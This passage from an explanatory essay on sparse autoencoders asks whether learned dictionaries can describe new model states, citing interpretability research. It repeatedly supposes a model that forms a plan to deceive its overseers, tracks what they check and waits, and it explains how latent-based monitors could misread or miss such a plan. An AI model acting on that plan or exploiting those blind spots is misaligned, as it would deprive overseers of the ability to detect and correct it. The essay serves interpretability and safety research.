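# Whether New Model Thinking Can Be Described with Features a Learned Dictionary Already Contains

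## Features, learned dictionaries and why new behaviour matters

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that interpretability researchers train to split the internal activity of a large language model into a list of reusable parts. Ideally, each part stands for something a person can recognise, such as Arabic script, a DNA sequence or a harmful request. Researchers use these lists to see what a model represents while it writes, to steer its output and to look for signs of trouble. But every list is learned from a finite sample of text, and it is an open question whether it still describes the model when the model does something new.

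### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the activation. In certain layers, each entry of this vector is called a neuron. Interpreting these numbers one at a time mostly fails. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) examined a layer of 512 neurons in a very small language model and found one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

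Most work on the problem therefore looks for directions. A direction is a fixed pattern across all the entries of the vector, and a feature is a direction that the model itself uses to represent something. According to the linear representation hypothesis, an activation is a sum of such directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present:

x ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Here x is the activation, the w's are feature directions and the f's are strengths. The classic example uses word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words. The vector for "king", minus the one for "man", plus the one for "woman", is close to the one for "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the hypothesis concerns only the final sum. The computation by which a model detects a feature is almost certainly nonlinear. The formal definition in *Feature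 Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), also requires the sum to approximate the activation for inputs drawn from a stated distribution. The hypothesis by itself therefore implies nothing about inputs from outside that distribution.

A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably needs many more features than that. In superposition, a model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. A reading along one direction then also picks up a little of every feature that overlaps with it, which is called interference.

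Shi and colleagues illustrate this by placing three features 120 degrees apart in two dimensions, which gives w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). Reading a feature back means multiplying each entry of the activation by the matching entry of the feature's direction, adding the results, and replacing a negative total with zero.

| Features present | Activation | Readings for features 1, 2, 3 |
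|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 at strength 2 | (2, 0) | 2, 0, 0 |
| Features 1 and 2 at strength 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three at strength 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

When three features share the space, one active alone is recovered exactly, and two active together are each recovered at half strength. All three together cancel out, so no method of reading can distinguish the result from an activation with no features present. Sharing is worthwhile only if features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. Elhage and colleagues found this tradeoff in small trained networks. With five features and two dimensions, a network kept only the two most important features when features were usually active, but stored extra ones by overlapping them when features were rare. Real layers have far more dimensions and much milder overlaps, so features are unlikely to cancel completely there.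 But the three-feature example shows how a code can work well on combinations that are common in training and badly on one that never occurred.

Not everyone accepts that superposition is why neurons look so muddled. In an October 2026 essay quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that the field misread the early evidence for it.

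### How a sparse autoencoder learns its directions

The worked example started with three known directions. In a trained language model, nobody knows the directions or how many there are, so an SAE has to estimate them from activations. Training the SAE produces a dictionary, a learned list of directions, and each entry is called a latent. Bricken and colleagues, like many others, also call the entries features. Shi and colleagues keep the separate word "latent" because researchers still have to establish whether a given latent matches any feature of the model.

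Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activations sampled from the small model, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. Later dictionaries are much larger. One for Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024, has 34 million latents, of which roughly 12 million ever fire.

An SAE handles one activation x at a time. Its first half, the encoder, multiplies x by a matrix and adds a bias, which yields one score per latent. An activation function (a standard term, unrelated to "activation" in the sense used above) then determines which latents fire and how strongly. The original choice was ReLU, which keeps positive scores and sets negative ones to zero:

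z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

Newer designs are stricter. JumpReLU also sets to zero any score below a threshold that the SAE learns for each latent, and TopK keeps a fixed number of the highest scores. Typically fewer than 1 per cent of latents fire on a given input, according to Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*. The second half of the SAE, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from those few:

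x̂ = Wz + b

Each column of W is the direction of one latent, z holds the latents' strengths, and b is a constant offset. This sum has the same form as the one in the linear representation hypothesis, but uses learned directions in place of the model's own.

Training adjusts the matrices and biases to make a loss as small as possible, on average, over all the sampled activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

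The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activation. The second penalises the use of latents, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Without some constraint of this kind, a dictionary with many more latents than the activation has dimensions could rebuild the activation in endless ways, most of them meaningless mixtures. The penalty also pushes latents' strengths below their proper values, because it grows with how strongly each latent fires. TopK avoids this by fixing the number of active latents, and JumpReLU by penalising that number instead of the strengths.

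Solving a separate search problem for each activation could identify the active latents more accurately. Bricken and colleagues preferred a single pass through an encoder, partly because it takes little enough compute to scale to billions of activations and partly because they worried that a stronger method might recover features that the model itself cannot access.

The loss does not depend on meaning or on what the model later does with the activation. Bricken and colleagues could therefore use the model's predictions as an independent check. When they removed the contribution of a latent that fired on Arabic script, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters. This is good evidence that this particular latent corresponds to something the model uses.

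The loss is also an average, so anything rare in the sample contributes little to it. Elhage and colleagues mention that language models know about people with a modest public presence, such as themselves, who probably come up in far fewer than one token in a million. A sample of 8 billion activations would then contain fewer than 8,000 from which to learn the direction for such a person, and it may contain none for something the model has not yet done.

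### What the standard measures leave open

Researchers usually report how sparse a dictionary is and how faithfully it rebuilds activations. L0 is the number of latents active on one activation, often given as an average over many. Reconstruction error is the difference x − x̂. Variance explained puts the size of that error on a common scale:

variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

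A variance explained of 1 means that the SAE reconstructs activations perfectly, and 0 means that it does no better than always guessing the average activation. Allowing a higher L0 generally lowers the error, so each figure is hard to interpret without the other. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries explained at least 65 per cent of the variance. The unexplained remainder is called dark matter.

You can't tell from the variance an SAE explains whether its dictionary contains the right directions. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, who drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, mixed them sparsely into artificial activations, and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents on the result. Two common designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance, yet only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a close match in the dictionary. A TopK SAE did recover 99.9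 per cent of the directions when the features fired at a similar, constant rate.

Squared error also weights a direction by how much activations vary along it, which can differ greatly from how much the model relies on it. In a case that Shi and colleagues take from Braun and colleagues, an ordinary SAE used 593 latents around one high-variance direction that had almost no effect on the model's output after the first token, while an SAE whose training took the model's output into account used two. Since these measures are averages, a dictionary can score well on them and still reconstruct an unusual activation badly.

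### Where the labels come from

A trained dictionary is only a table of numbers. To find out what a latent stands for, researchers run text through the model, collect the passages on which the latent fires most strongly, and look for what they have in common. The Arabic latent is one of the clear cases. Arabic script made up 0.13 per cent of the tokens in the data but 81 per cent of those on which the latent fired. The share was 98 per cent among strong firings and 25 per cent among the weakest, so the label fits best on the strong firings that researchers examine.

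Nobody can label a hundred thousand latents by hand, so language models now write most labels. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a typical method. A language model receives ten documents on which the latent fires, with the relevant tokens marked, and ten on which it does not, and infers what makes the latent fire. Other language models then score the labels, for instance by trying to predict from a label where the latent will fire. Kim and colleagues object that the process has no ground truth to check against, and that errors in the final judgement can easily go undetected.

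People readily find patterns in sets of top examples. Shi and colleagues recount a study by Bolukbasi and colleagues of BERT, an older language model, in which annotators saw a pattern in 80 per cent of the top-example sets for single entries of the activation, 82 per cent of those for random directions, and 14 per cent of random sets of sentences. The last figure shows that the annotators were not seeing patterns everywhere, but a convincing set of top examples still does not show that the model uses the direction.

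Top examples also don't show when a latent should have fired but didn't. To test for this, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, collected 15 passages per latent from a sample of 2 million tokens, had a language model write new passages of the same kind, and counted how often the latent fired on the new ones. Among 1,347 latents that scored well on interpretability, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 of those fired on a fifth or fewer. Most latents did well, but a good interpretability score did not guarantee that a latent would fire reliably on similar text. The test excluded latents with fewer than 15 examples in the sample, so it did not measure how the rarest latents behave, and those may matter most in an unusual situation.

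### The hope of checking every feature

Researchers want a complete list for safety reasons. In *Interpretability*, written for Open Philanthropy's 2021 request for research proposals, Chris Olah distinguishes safety problems that developers can anticipate and test for from those that nobody thought to test for. Programmers catch unanticipated faults in ordinary software by reading the code, and Olah wanted researchers to be able to read neural networks in the same way. The extreme case is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named a treacherous turn. A model behaves well during training because it recognises that it is being trained, then pursues other goals once training ends, so tests that resemble training would miss the problem.

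Elhage and colleagues, including Olah, suggested that if researchers could enumerate every feature in a model, they could make statements that begin "for all features". For example, they might show that no deception feature takes part in certain computations. They did not expect to find a model with no deception feature at all, since a model that represents the world has to represent the deceit in it. They also wrote that such an account has to hold both on and off the training distribution. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) describes the goal as making claims like "a model will never lie", which concern the worst case in unfamiliar conditions. He calls the idea of reaching them through a complete set of features vague and highly speculative.

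Checking features one at a time would not be enough even with a complete list. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind made this point about neurons in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, saying that a neuron that recognises pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks. The larger ambition has also lost support. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* dates this to 2024 and 2025, and Nanda describes his team's move to a "more pragmatic vision" in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

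More modest uses of a dictionary still need it to work in new conditions. A monitor that watches a few latents for signs of deceit works only if those latents fire when the deceit takes a form nobody has seen. A full audit covers the model's later behaviour only as long as the model keeps building its activations from directions in the dictionary. A problem that nobody thought to test for is likely to have few or no examples in the text from which researchers learned the dictionary and its labels.

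A model in the middle of a long task might form a plan to deceive its overseers that is unlike any in its training text. The plan may be a new combination of familiar pieces, such as a false statement, a guess about what the overseers will check and an intention to wait. Existing latents would then fire together in a new pattern, and a researcher could in principle read the plan from them. Alternatively, the model may represent an essential part of the plan along a direction missing from the dictionary, in which case the latents would describe the rest of the activation but omit that part. The question is which of these happens, and how a researcher could tell from the latents.

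## What counts as a new state, and what counts as decomposing it

Whether the dictionary's latents can describe a new deceptive plan depends on what "new" means and on how strict the test for a description is. If the test is loose enough, any dictionary can describe any state.

### New to the model, the dictionary or the investigator

A state is new to the model if nothing in the model's training resembled it. It is new to the dictionary if the SAE's training sample contained nothing like it, and new to the investigator if nobody knew that the model represents such a thing. A state can be new in any one of these senses without being new in the others.

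Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, created a state that was new to the model but known to the investigators. They placed ordinary words such as "apple" and "sand" at random on a square grid, then gave Llama-3.1-8B a long sequence of words generated by stepping between neighbouring words. The model's training data included the words but cannot have included that grid. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, studied states that were new to the dictionary. They trained SAEs on the base version of Gemma 2 2B and then applied them to the version tuned to follow instructions. The tuned model had learned to hold conversations, but the SAEs had not been trained on any of its activations.

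In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) consider concepts that are new to the investigator. They try to explain why SAEs do well in some studies and badly in others. SAEs do badly when the researcher names a concept beforehand, as in detecting whether a name belongs to a basketball player. On 113 such tasks, latents gave no advantage over a simple classifier that used the raw activations. The good results come from tasks where the researcher is trying to find the concept, such as learning which concepts in news headlines predict how many readers engage with them. In another example, a language model had just written "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" as the first line of a couplet. Latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before the second line began, which suggested that the model had planned its rhyme. Further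 experiments confirmed this.

The couplet is a real discovery, but the dictionary already had latents for rabbits and for rhymes, and the surprise was when they fired. Such successes are therefore weak evidence that a dictionary covers states absent from its training sample. Peng and colleagues also note that a discovery can hold up even if the latent is unreliable, because the researcher can check whether the concept really predicts the outcome. An unreliable latent does direct harm when it is used for detection, which includes monitoring for deception.

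Whether a state is new to the dictionary matters most for the question of what the dictionary contains. A model might have practised a deception many times in training, but the dictionary could still lack a direction for it if the sample it was learned from included no such episodes.

### Four ways for a deceptive plan to be new

The simplest case is a new combination of known features, such as the false statement, the guess about checks and the intention to wait. The dictionary already contains each feature, so the only doubt is whether the SAE still activates the right latents when they occur together.

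A plan may instead rely on a feature that the model has and the dictionary lacks. Suppose the model uses a separate direction to represent whether overseers carry out a check or only announce it. The model may already have had this feature when the dictionary was trained, but the dictionary lacks it because the training sample rarely or never included it.

Plans also involve relations, such as who deceives whom. "The model deceives the overseer" and "the overseer deceives the model" have the same two parties and the same act. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats". If an activation were just the sum of one direction per word, the two sentences would have identical activations, because addition ignores order. Language models can tell such sentences apart, so their activations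 must contain more than a list of the parties. Cognitive scientists use the term "binding problem" for the question of how a system represents who does what to whom.

McCoy and colleagues propose that models solve it by pairing each item with a role. Each item has a vector f and each role a vector r. The model multiplies every entry of f by every entry of r, an operation written ⊗, and adds up the results for all the pairs:

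x ≈ W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

W and b reshape the sum to fit the activation. For example, let the model be (1, 0) and the overseer (0, 1), and let the role of deceiver be (1, 0) and that of deceived (0, 1). Before W is applied, the sum is (1, 0, 0, 1) when the model deceives the overseer and (0, 1, 1, 0) when the overseer deceives the model. The two sums no longer coincide, and no position is non-zero in both.

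To test whether models compose pairs in this way, McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula to activations, withholding some pairs from the fitting but not from the model's training. If a model stored every pair as a separate unit, the formula would place n withheld items correctly only by chance, once in n! attempts. It did substantially better than that for almost all the models they examined. A model may therefore represent a new relation among familiar parties without any new ingredient. A dictionary could still lack a latent for that relation, because the formula gives every pair its own direction. For example, it could contain a latent for the overseer as deceiver but none for the overseer as deceived.

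Other work finds binding in a few dedicated directions. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models attach matching vectors to an entity and its attribute, as a sort of shared tag. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied longer passages in which each entity has several relations, for example where a table was made and where it was designed. They found a grid in activation space, in which one direction encodes which entity a word belongs to and another encodes which relation, both numbered in the order the text introduces them. When they shifted an activation by one cell, the model's preference moved towards the answer that fitted the new cell, while shifts in random directions had little or no effect. A latent for such a direction would mean something like "belongs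 to the second entity mentioned", so a researcher would still have to go back to the text to learn which entity that is.

The last possibility is structure that the model builds during the conversation. In the word-grid experiment, neighbours on the grid came to have similar activations as the sequence grew longer, and the model's next-word predictions improved sharply soon afterwards. Park and colleagues also took the days of the week, which the model already represents in a circle, and put them in a scrambled order around a ring. The usual weekly circle stayed in the two directions of greatest variation, and the new ring appeared in the next two. When Lubana and colleagues repeated the grid experiment on Gemma 2 2B, the grid was clear in the activations, but the latents of standard SAEs reflected it only partially.

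During a long task, a model might similarly arrange the files it works on by how closely its overseers watch them. Each file would have a familiar label, and the important information would lie in the distances between the files. It is less clear how much a model could do with such an arrangement. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that models do form arrangements of this kind but struggle to use them.

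### Why some decomposition always exists

In a weak sense, a dictionary describes all four kinds of plan. The latent directions of a large dictionary normally span the activation space, so any activation the model could produce exactly equals a weighted sum of them, as long as the sum may use thousands of latents and give some of them negative weights. Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 dimensions, so 2,304 latents are enough if none is a weighted sum of the others, and dictionaries usually have many more.

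Random directions would do this just as well as learned ones. In this sense, every state "decomposes into known latents", so no experiment could count against the claim that a new state does.

The decomposition is also not unique, which is why SAE training needs a sparsity constraint. Suppose a dictionary for two dimensions has latents at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (0.6, 0.8) can then be written as the third latent at strength 1, as the other two at strengths 0.6 and 0.8, or as any blend of these. The constraint favours the single latent. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that, under suitable conditions on the dictionary, only one sufficiently sparse decomposition exists.

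### What a useful decomposition requires

A decomposition is informative if it uses few latents, gives them only positive strengths, comes from the trained encoder, and relies on labels that keep their meaning. A new state's decomposition could fail any of these conditions.

Some versions of the linear representation hypothesis already include the requirement of few latents. The definition in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) allows at most k active directions, where k is far smaller than the number available but otherwise unspecified. Lubana and colleagues found that activations vary along more dimensions the further into a text they occur, presumably because later tokens carry more context. A TopK SAE allows the same number of latents at every token, so it may allow too few to describe a plan that takes shape late in a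 long task.

Strengths have to be positive because they measure how much of a feature is present, and a negative amount of a feature such as Arabic script has no clear meaning. The usual encoders ensure that strengths are positive.

Even when a dictionary contains the right directions, its encoder can select the wrong ones. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that an ordinary SAE cannot avoid such errors entirely. Their theorem assumes that there are more features than dimensions, that two or more features can be active at once, and that the directions are spread out well enough for a slower method to recover the features' strengths. Under these assumptions, no encoder consisting of one matrix followed by a simple nonlinearity can recover the strengths for every permitted combination of features. With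 16 features in 8 dimensions, for instance, the encoder's 16 scores are all weighted sums of the same 8 numbers, so they cannot vary independently.

Bricken and colleagues decided against the slower method, per-sample sparse coding, which runs a separate search for each activation. The theorem doesn't identify which combinations an encoder will get wrong, and an encoder can still be accurate on those that are common in its training. In tests on withheld combinations, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that badly learned directions hurt performance more than the encoder did.

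Labels are a separate problem, since a latent can fire correctly while its label misleads. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on general questions to find a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separates true answers to yes/no questions from false ones. They included prompts that told the model to answer with the opposite of the truth, so that the direction would track truth rather than the answer the model was about to give. Then they replayed a conversation in which a model discusses its own consciousness. The direction still separated true from false answers to general questions, but it reversed on questions about the topic, such as whether the model has subjective experiences, so false answers scored as true.

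The reversal seems to depend on the role the model is playing. In a staged argument between two copies of a model, the scores swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking, but they changed much less after science-fiction stories. Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, and they studied directions found by a classifier instead of SAE latents. But they point out that SAE interpretation usually assumes a latent means the same thing throughout a text. That assumption may well fail when a model's own output has led it into a deceptive role.

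### Three features that a small dictionary lacks

Suppose a dictionary has only two latents, e₁ = (1, 0), labelled "false statement", and e₂ = (0, 1), labelled "waiting". The encoder computes strengths as in the earlier example of three features in two dimensions. The model has one more feature, which the dictionary lacks, and only that feature is active, at strength 1. The table shows the outcome for three possible directions of that feature. In the second row, the space has a third dimension, where both latents are zero.

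| Direction of the missing feature | Strengths of e₁ and e₂ | Rebuilt activation | Squared length lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 and 0.8 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0% |
| (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.6 and 0 | (0.6, 0, 0) | 64% |
| (−1, 0) | 0 and 0 | (0, 0) | 100% |

The feature at (0.6, 0.8) is the most troubling. It might represent testing whether the overseers are paying attention, but the SAE rebuilds the activation perfectly from two latents with positive strengths. A researcher would conclude that the model is representing a false statement and waiting, when it is representing neither. The activation would be the same if those two known features were active at strengths 0.6 and 0.8, so the researcher can't distinguish the two cases from this activation alone. Doing so takes other evidence, such as how the model later uses the direction.

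With the feature at (0.6, 0, 0.8), the "false statement" latent fires at 0.6 and the reconstruction loses the third component, which accounts for 0.8² = 0.64 of the total squared length of 1. The reconstruction error in this case at least shows that something is missing, but it points along (0, 0, 1), which is only part of the missing feature.

A feature at (−1, 0) activates no latents. It lies along a line the dictionary already has, but the encoder discards it because its score is negative. In a dictionary with more latents, a different latent may fire instead. If we add one at about (−0.82, 0.57), which has a cosine of −0.82 with e₁, it fires at 0.82 and the loss drops from 100 to 33 per cent. (The cosine of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.) Despite the lower loss, the new latent's label may have nothing to do with the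 feature.

Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, found this pattern in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Theirs was for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, and they computed it by subtracting the average activation on uncorrigible or neutral answers from the average on corrigible ones. One latent fired strongly on the subtracted answers, so the steering vector pointed away from it, and the SAE gave it a strength of zero. A second latent, with a cosine similarity of −0.82 to the first, fired on the steering vector even though it rarely fired on either set of answers.

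Steering vectors are an extreme input for an SAE because the subtraction that produces them removes the large constant part that ordinary activations share. Mayne and colleagues fed the SAE a vector of zeros, and the latents that fired most were nearly the same as for the steering vector. The top one had a strength of 95 for the steering vector and 89 for the zeros. These latents' strengths came almost entirely from the encoder's bias. A model's activations, even unusual ones, are probably closer to the SAE's training data. Still, strong latents with readable labels may not reflect anything in the input.

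### The same cases in thousands of dimensions

Two latents fill a plane, which makes a perfect misreading easy. Real activations have far more room. Suppose the missing feature points in a random direction in d = 2,304 dimensions, and the dictionary has m = 16,384 latents, a common size for Gemma 2 2B, also in random directions. The cosine between two random directions is close to zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, or about 0.02. The best of m tries comes to roughly

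√(2 ln m / d) = √(2 × 9.70 / 2,304) ≈ 0.09

A single latent captures a share of the feature's squared length equal to the square of its cosine with the feature, so the closest match captures less than 1 per cent. A bigger dictionary hardly helps, because this share grows only with the logarithm of m. With 34 million random latents, as many as in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, the best match would still capture only about 1.5 per cent. The best-matching hundred of the 16,384 latents would together capture about a quarter, but their labels would have nothing to do with the feature. On this model, a missing feature is mostly lost, which is similar to the second row of the table but worse.

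Real directions are not random. Mayne and colleagues found two latents with a cosine of −0.82, about 39 standard deviations from the zero expected of random directions. Models tend to give related features related directions, so a new form of deceit may well point partly towards existing latents for lying or secrecy. The closer it lies to a few of them, the more it will look like a plausible mixture of familiar features, and the less of it will show up as error.

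## The view that new states are new combinations of stable features

The optimistic view is that dictionaries rarely lack an important direction, because a model has a fixed stock of features and handles new situations by combining them in new ways, much as a writer makes new sentences from old words. A dictionary that has learned those features will therefore still work when the model does something it has never done before.

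The argument holds only if three premises are true: the model has a stable set of features, it reuses them when it behaves competently in new situations, and a good dictionary recovers them.

### Room for new combinations

A dictionary can describe far more states than it has latents. If 50 of 16,384 latents are active at once, the number of possible sets is

16,384! / (50! × 16,334!) ≈ 10¹⁴⁶

This count ignores differences in how strongly the features are active. A sample of 8 billion activations, like the one Bricken and colleagues used, can contain at most about one in 10¹³⁶ of these sets of active features. Nearly every possible combination is therefore new to the dictionary, so a new combination is not unusual.

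A plan might involve only a few features, though, and small sets are less likely to be new. An activation with 50 active latents contains 19,600 sets of three, so 8 billion activations contain about 1.6 × 10¹⁴, while only 7.3 × 10¹¹ different sets of three exist. If all latents fired independently and equally often, each set of three would appear about 200 times in the sample, and the average set of four less than once. Real latents differ enormously in how often they fire, so even some pairs of rare latents will never occur together.

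These counts show only that a dictionary has room for new states. A dictionary of 16,384 random directions would allow exactly as many sets.

### Whether a stable set of features exists

The most developed defence of stable features is the atomic theory that Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) set out in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. It begins with a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis. Their postulate is that a model has M feature directions, the columns of a matrix A, such that for every input x

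f(x) = A z(x)

Here f(x) is the activation and z(x) lists the strengths of the M features, which they call atoms. At most K strengths are above zero, and none is negative. The directions must also not overlap too much. For some fixed γ > 0, every list v with at most 2K non-zero entries has to satisfy

‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

Two lists with K nonzero strengths each differ in at most 2K entries, so this condition ensures that different lists produce different activations. The earlier example of three features 120 degrees apart meets the condition if only one feature can be active at a time. The example fails the condition if two can be active, because 2K is then 4 and the list (1, 1, 1), which has only three nonzero entries, gives an activation of zero.

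Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved that the number of features a layer can store can grow exponentially with its number of neurons, even if the next layer has to read each feature linearly. This makes a large set of stable features possible, but a model could also have many more features than any dictionary has latents.

Theorem 1 of the atomic theory compares the atoms with rival dictionaries that also rebuild every activation exactly and meet the same kind of overlap condition. Every rival needs at least K latents on some activation, and a rival with fewer than M directions needs at least 2K, twice as many as the atoms. A rival with M directions and at most K active at once, like the atoms, must be the same dictionary in a different order. The theorem does not exclude rivals with more than M directions.

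Peng, Kleinberg and Garg illustrate the intuition with a person who looks out of the window every day and sees a tree by a sidewalk. With a very small vocabulary, this person might have a single word, "sidewalktree". To describe a tree standing alone, they would need to add a second word, "nosidewalk", to cancel the sidewalk half of the first. If they had separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk", they would need only "tree". Having to describe each thing separately therefore favors a vocabulary of simpler words.

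That pressure exists only if trees sometimes appear without sidewalks. Theorem 1 requires a much stronger condition, called richness. For every possible set of K atoms, the model must have activations that use that set, with strengths varied enough that no finite collection of lower-dimensional subspaces contains all of those activations. With 16,384 atoms and K = 50, suitable inputs would have to exist for each of the 10¹⁴⁶ sets. Many of those sets may not correspond to any text that anyone could write.

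The theorems have computer-checked proofs, so the dispute is about their assumptions. A sceptic who doubts that models have a fixed set of features will reject the postulate, because it assumes that the same atoms account for every activation on every input, including unprecedented ones. Theorem 1 shows that such a set would be unique under the richness condition, but not that it exists. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg acknowledge this, and add that one could take such a strong conclusion as evidence against the hypothesis.

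### Whether competent behaviour reuses features

A model has to handle far more situations than its training data contained, so it can't have a separate feature for each. Researchers who study the model have a similar problem, because the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Olah (2023) argues in *Distributed Representations* that researchers must break representations into independent components to escape this "curse of dimensionality".

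In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) asked what a model's vectors must look like for recombination to work. They treated each image as a combination of concepts, such as shape, colour and position. A linear classifier for each concept, trained on some of the combinations, had to be right on all the others and give the same probabilities whichever permitted training set it learned from. For concepts with two values and a standard training method, they proved that each image's vector must be a sum of one part per concept, and that changing one concept must move the vector at right angles to the change from any other. If six concepts each have ten values, 60 parts are enough to build a million combinations.

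Real image models fit this description only partly. Across the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families, sums of this kind explained roughly 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in the dimensions that the classifiers used, compared with 12 to 42 per cent for a random baseline. Models that fit such sums more closely were also more accurate on unseen combinations, which is good evidence that recombination and linear structure are linked.

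The same work implies that features cannot be recombined without limit. Uselis and colleagues proved that linear classifiers can get every combination of concepts right only if the space has at least as many dimensions as there are concepts. A language model in superposition has more features than dimensions, so linear classifiers cannot read every combination correctly. The model has to rely on few features being active at once, as the atomic theory assumes. Uselis and colleagues also leave out relations, such as which attribute belongs to which object, although a deceptive plan depends on them.

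A different argument for reuse comes from learning theory. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) starts from a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, in which "grue" means green until 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards. Every emerald anyone has seen fits "emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "emeralds are green", so the puzzle is why we should expect emeralds to be green after that date. The paper's answer is that the "green" rule needs only one feature, whether the object is an emerald, while the "grue" rule also needs the date, and a rule that uses fewer features has fewer ways to fail when conditions change.

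Their theorem makes this precise. Suppose that the true rule and the learned rule each depend on at most k of n features. Ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors, learning requires about

(v + k log n) / ε

examples, where v measures how flexible the rules are and ε is the error one is willing to accept. With high probability, every k-sparse rule that fits all the examples then has an error of at most ε on new data, provided that the features used by either rule have the same joint distribution as in training. All other features can change in any way. Aaronson and colleagues prove a similar result for rules that depend on a few directions in the input space, which is closer to how language models seem to represent features.

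Aaronson and colleagues also illustrated the idea with US census data. They trained simple classifiers on Californians to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then tested them on Texans. A classifier that used about 100 of the 711 available columns was 86.8 per cent accurate in Texas, while one that used about 700 was 77.3 per cent accurate. The two did almost equally well on Californians held out of training. The experiment shows an association between sparsity and generalisation, but it does not test the theorem's condition, because they compared California and Texas one column at a time rather than jointly.

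The condition on the joint distribution greatly limits how much the theorem supports the recombination view. Suppose the right answer depends only on x₁, and x₂ was always 0 in training. A learned rule that is right when x₂ is 0 and wrong when x₂ is 1 fits the training data perfectly but fails on every new case where x₂ is 1. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee when a feature the learned rule uses takes an unfamiliar value, or when familiar values of such features occur in an unfamiliar combination.

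For a deceptive plan, the theorem could therefore explain why a model's competence survives a change of topic or language that is irrelevant to the plan. It gives no guarantee if the plan combines a false statement, a guess about checks and an intention to wait, and these three never occurred together in training. A looser version of the theorem allows relevant combinations to be rarer in training than in the new data. If their frequency in training can be as low as r times their frequency in the new data, where r is between 0 and 1, the number of examples needed grows roughly as 1/r. For a combination that never occurred in training, r is zero and no number of examples is enough.

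Even where the theorem applies, it is about right answers, which a network could reach without using stable internal features. The argument from competence also concerns only plans that are new to the model. A deception that the model practised often in training may have its own feature rather than being represented as a combination of older ones.

### Which features a dictionary recovers

Even if the model has stable features and reuses them, a dictionary may fail to find them. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that neither the linear representation hypothesis nor superposition guarantees that a learned dictionary uniquely recovers the intended concepts.

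The atomic theory's Theorem 2 gives conditions under which a dictionary with fewer latents than the model has atoms recovers some of them. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs in the dictionary's training data on which atom i is active. Rank the atoms from most to least common, and let T(m) be the sum of pᵢ over all atoms after the first m. A dictionary with m latents then recovers every atom for which

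pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

C is a constant that depends on neither m nor M. To recover an atom, the dictionary must have a latent that points in nearly the same direction and fires on nearly the same inputs.

The proof starts with a simple dictionary that keeps the m most common atoms and drops the rest, which has an average error at most proportional to T(m). The theorem assumes that the trained dictionary's error is within a constant factor of the best possible, so its error is also at most proportional to T(m). If the trained dictionary failed to represent a common enough atom, its error would exceed this bound. The harder part of the proof shows that the dictionary must use the same latent for the atom throughout, and can't approximate it with different mixtures on different inputs.

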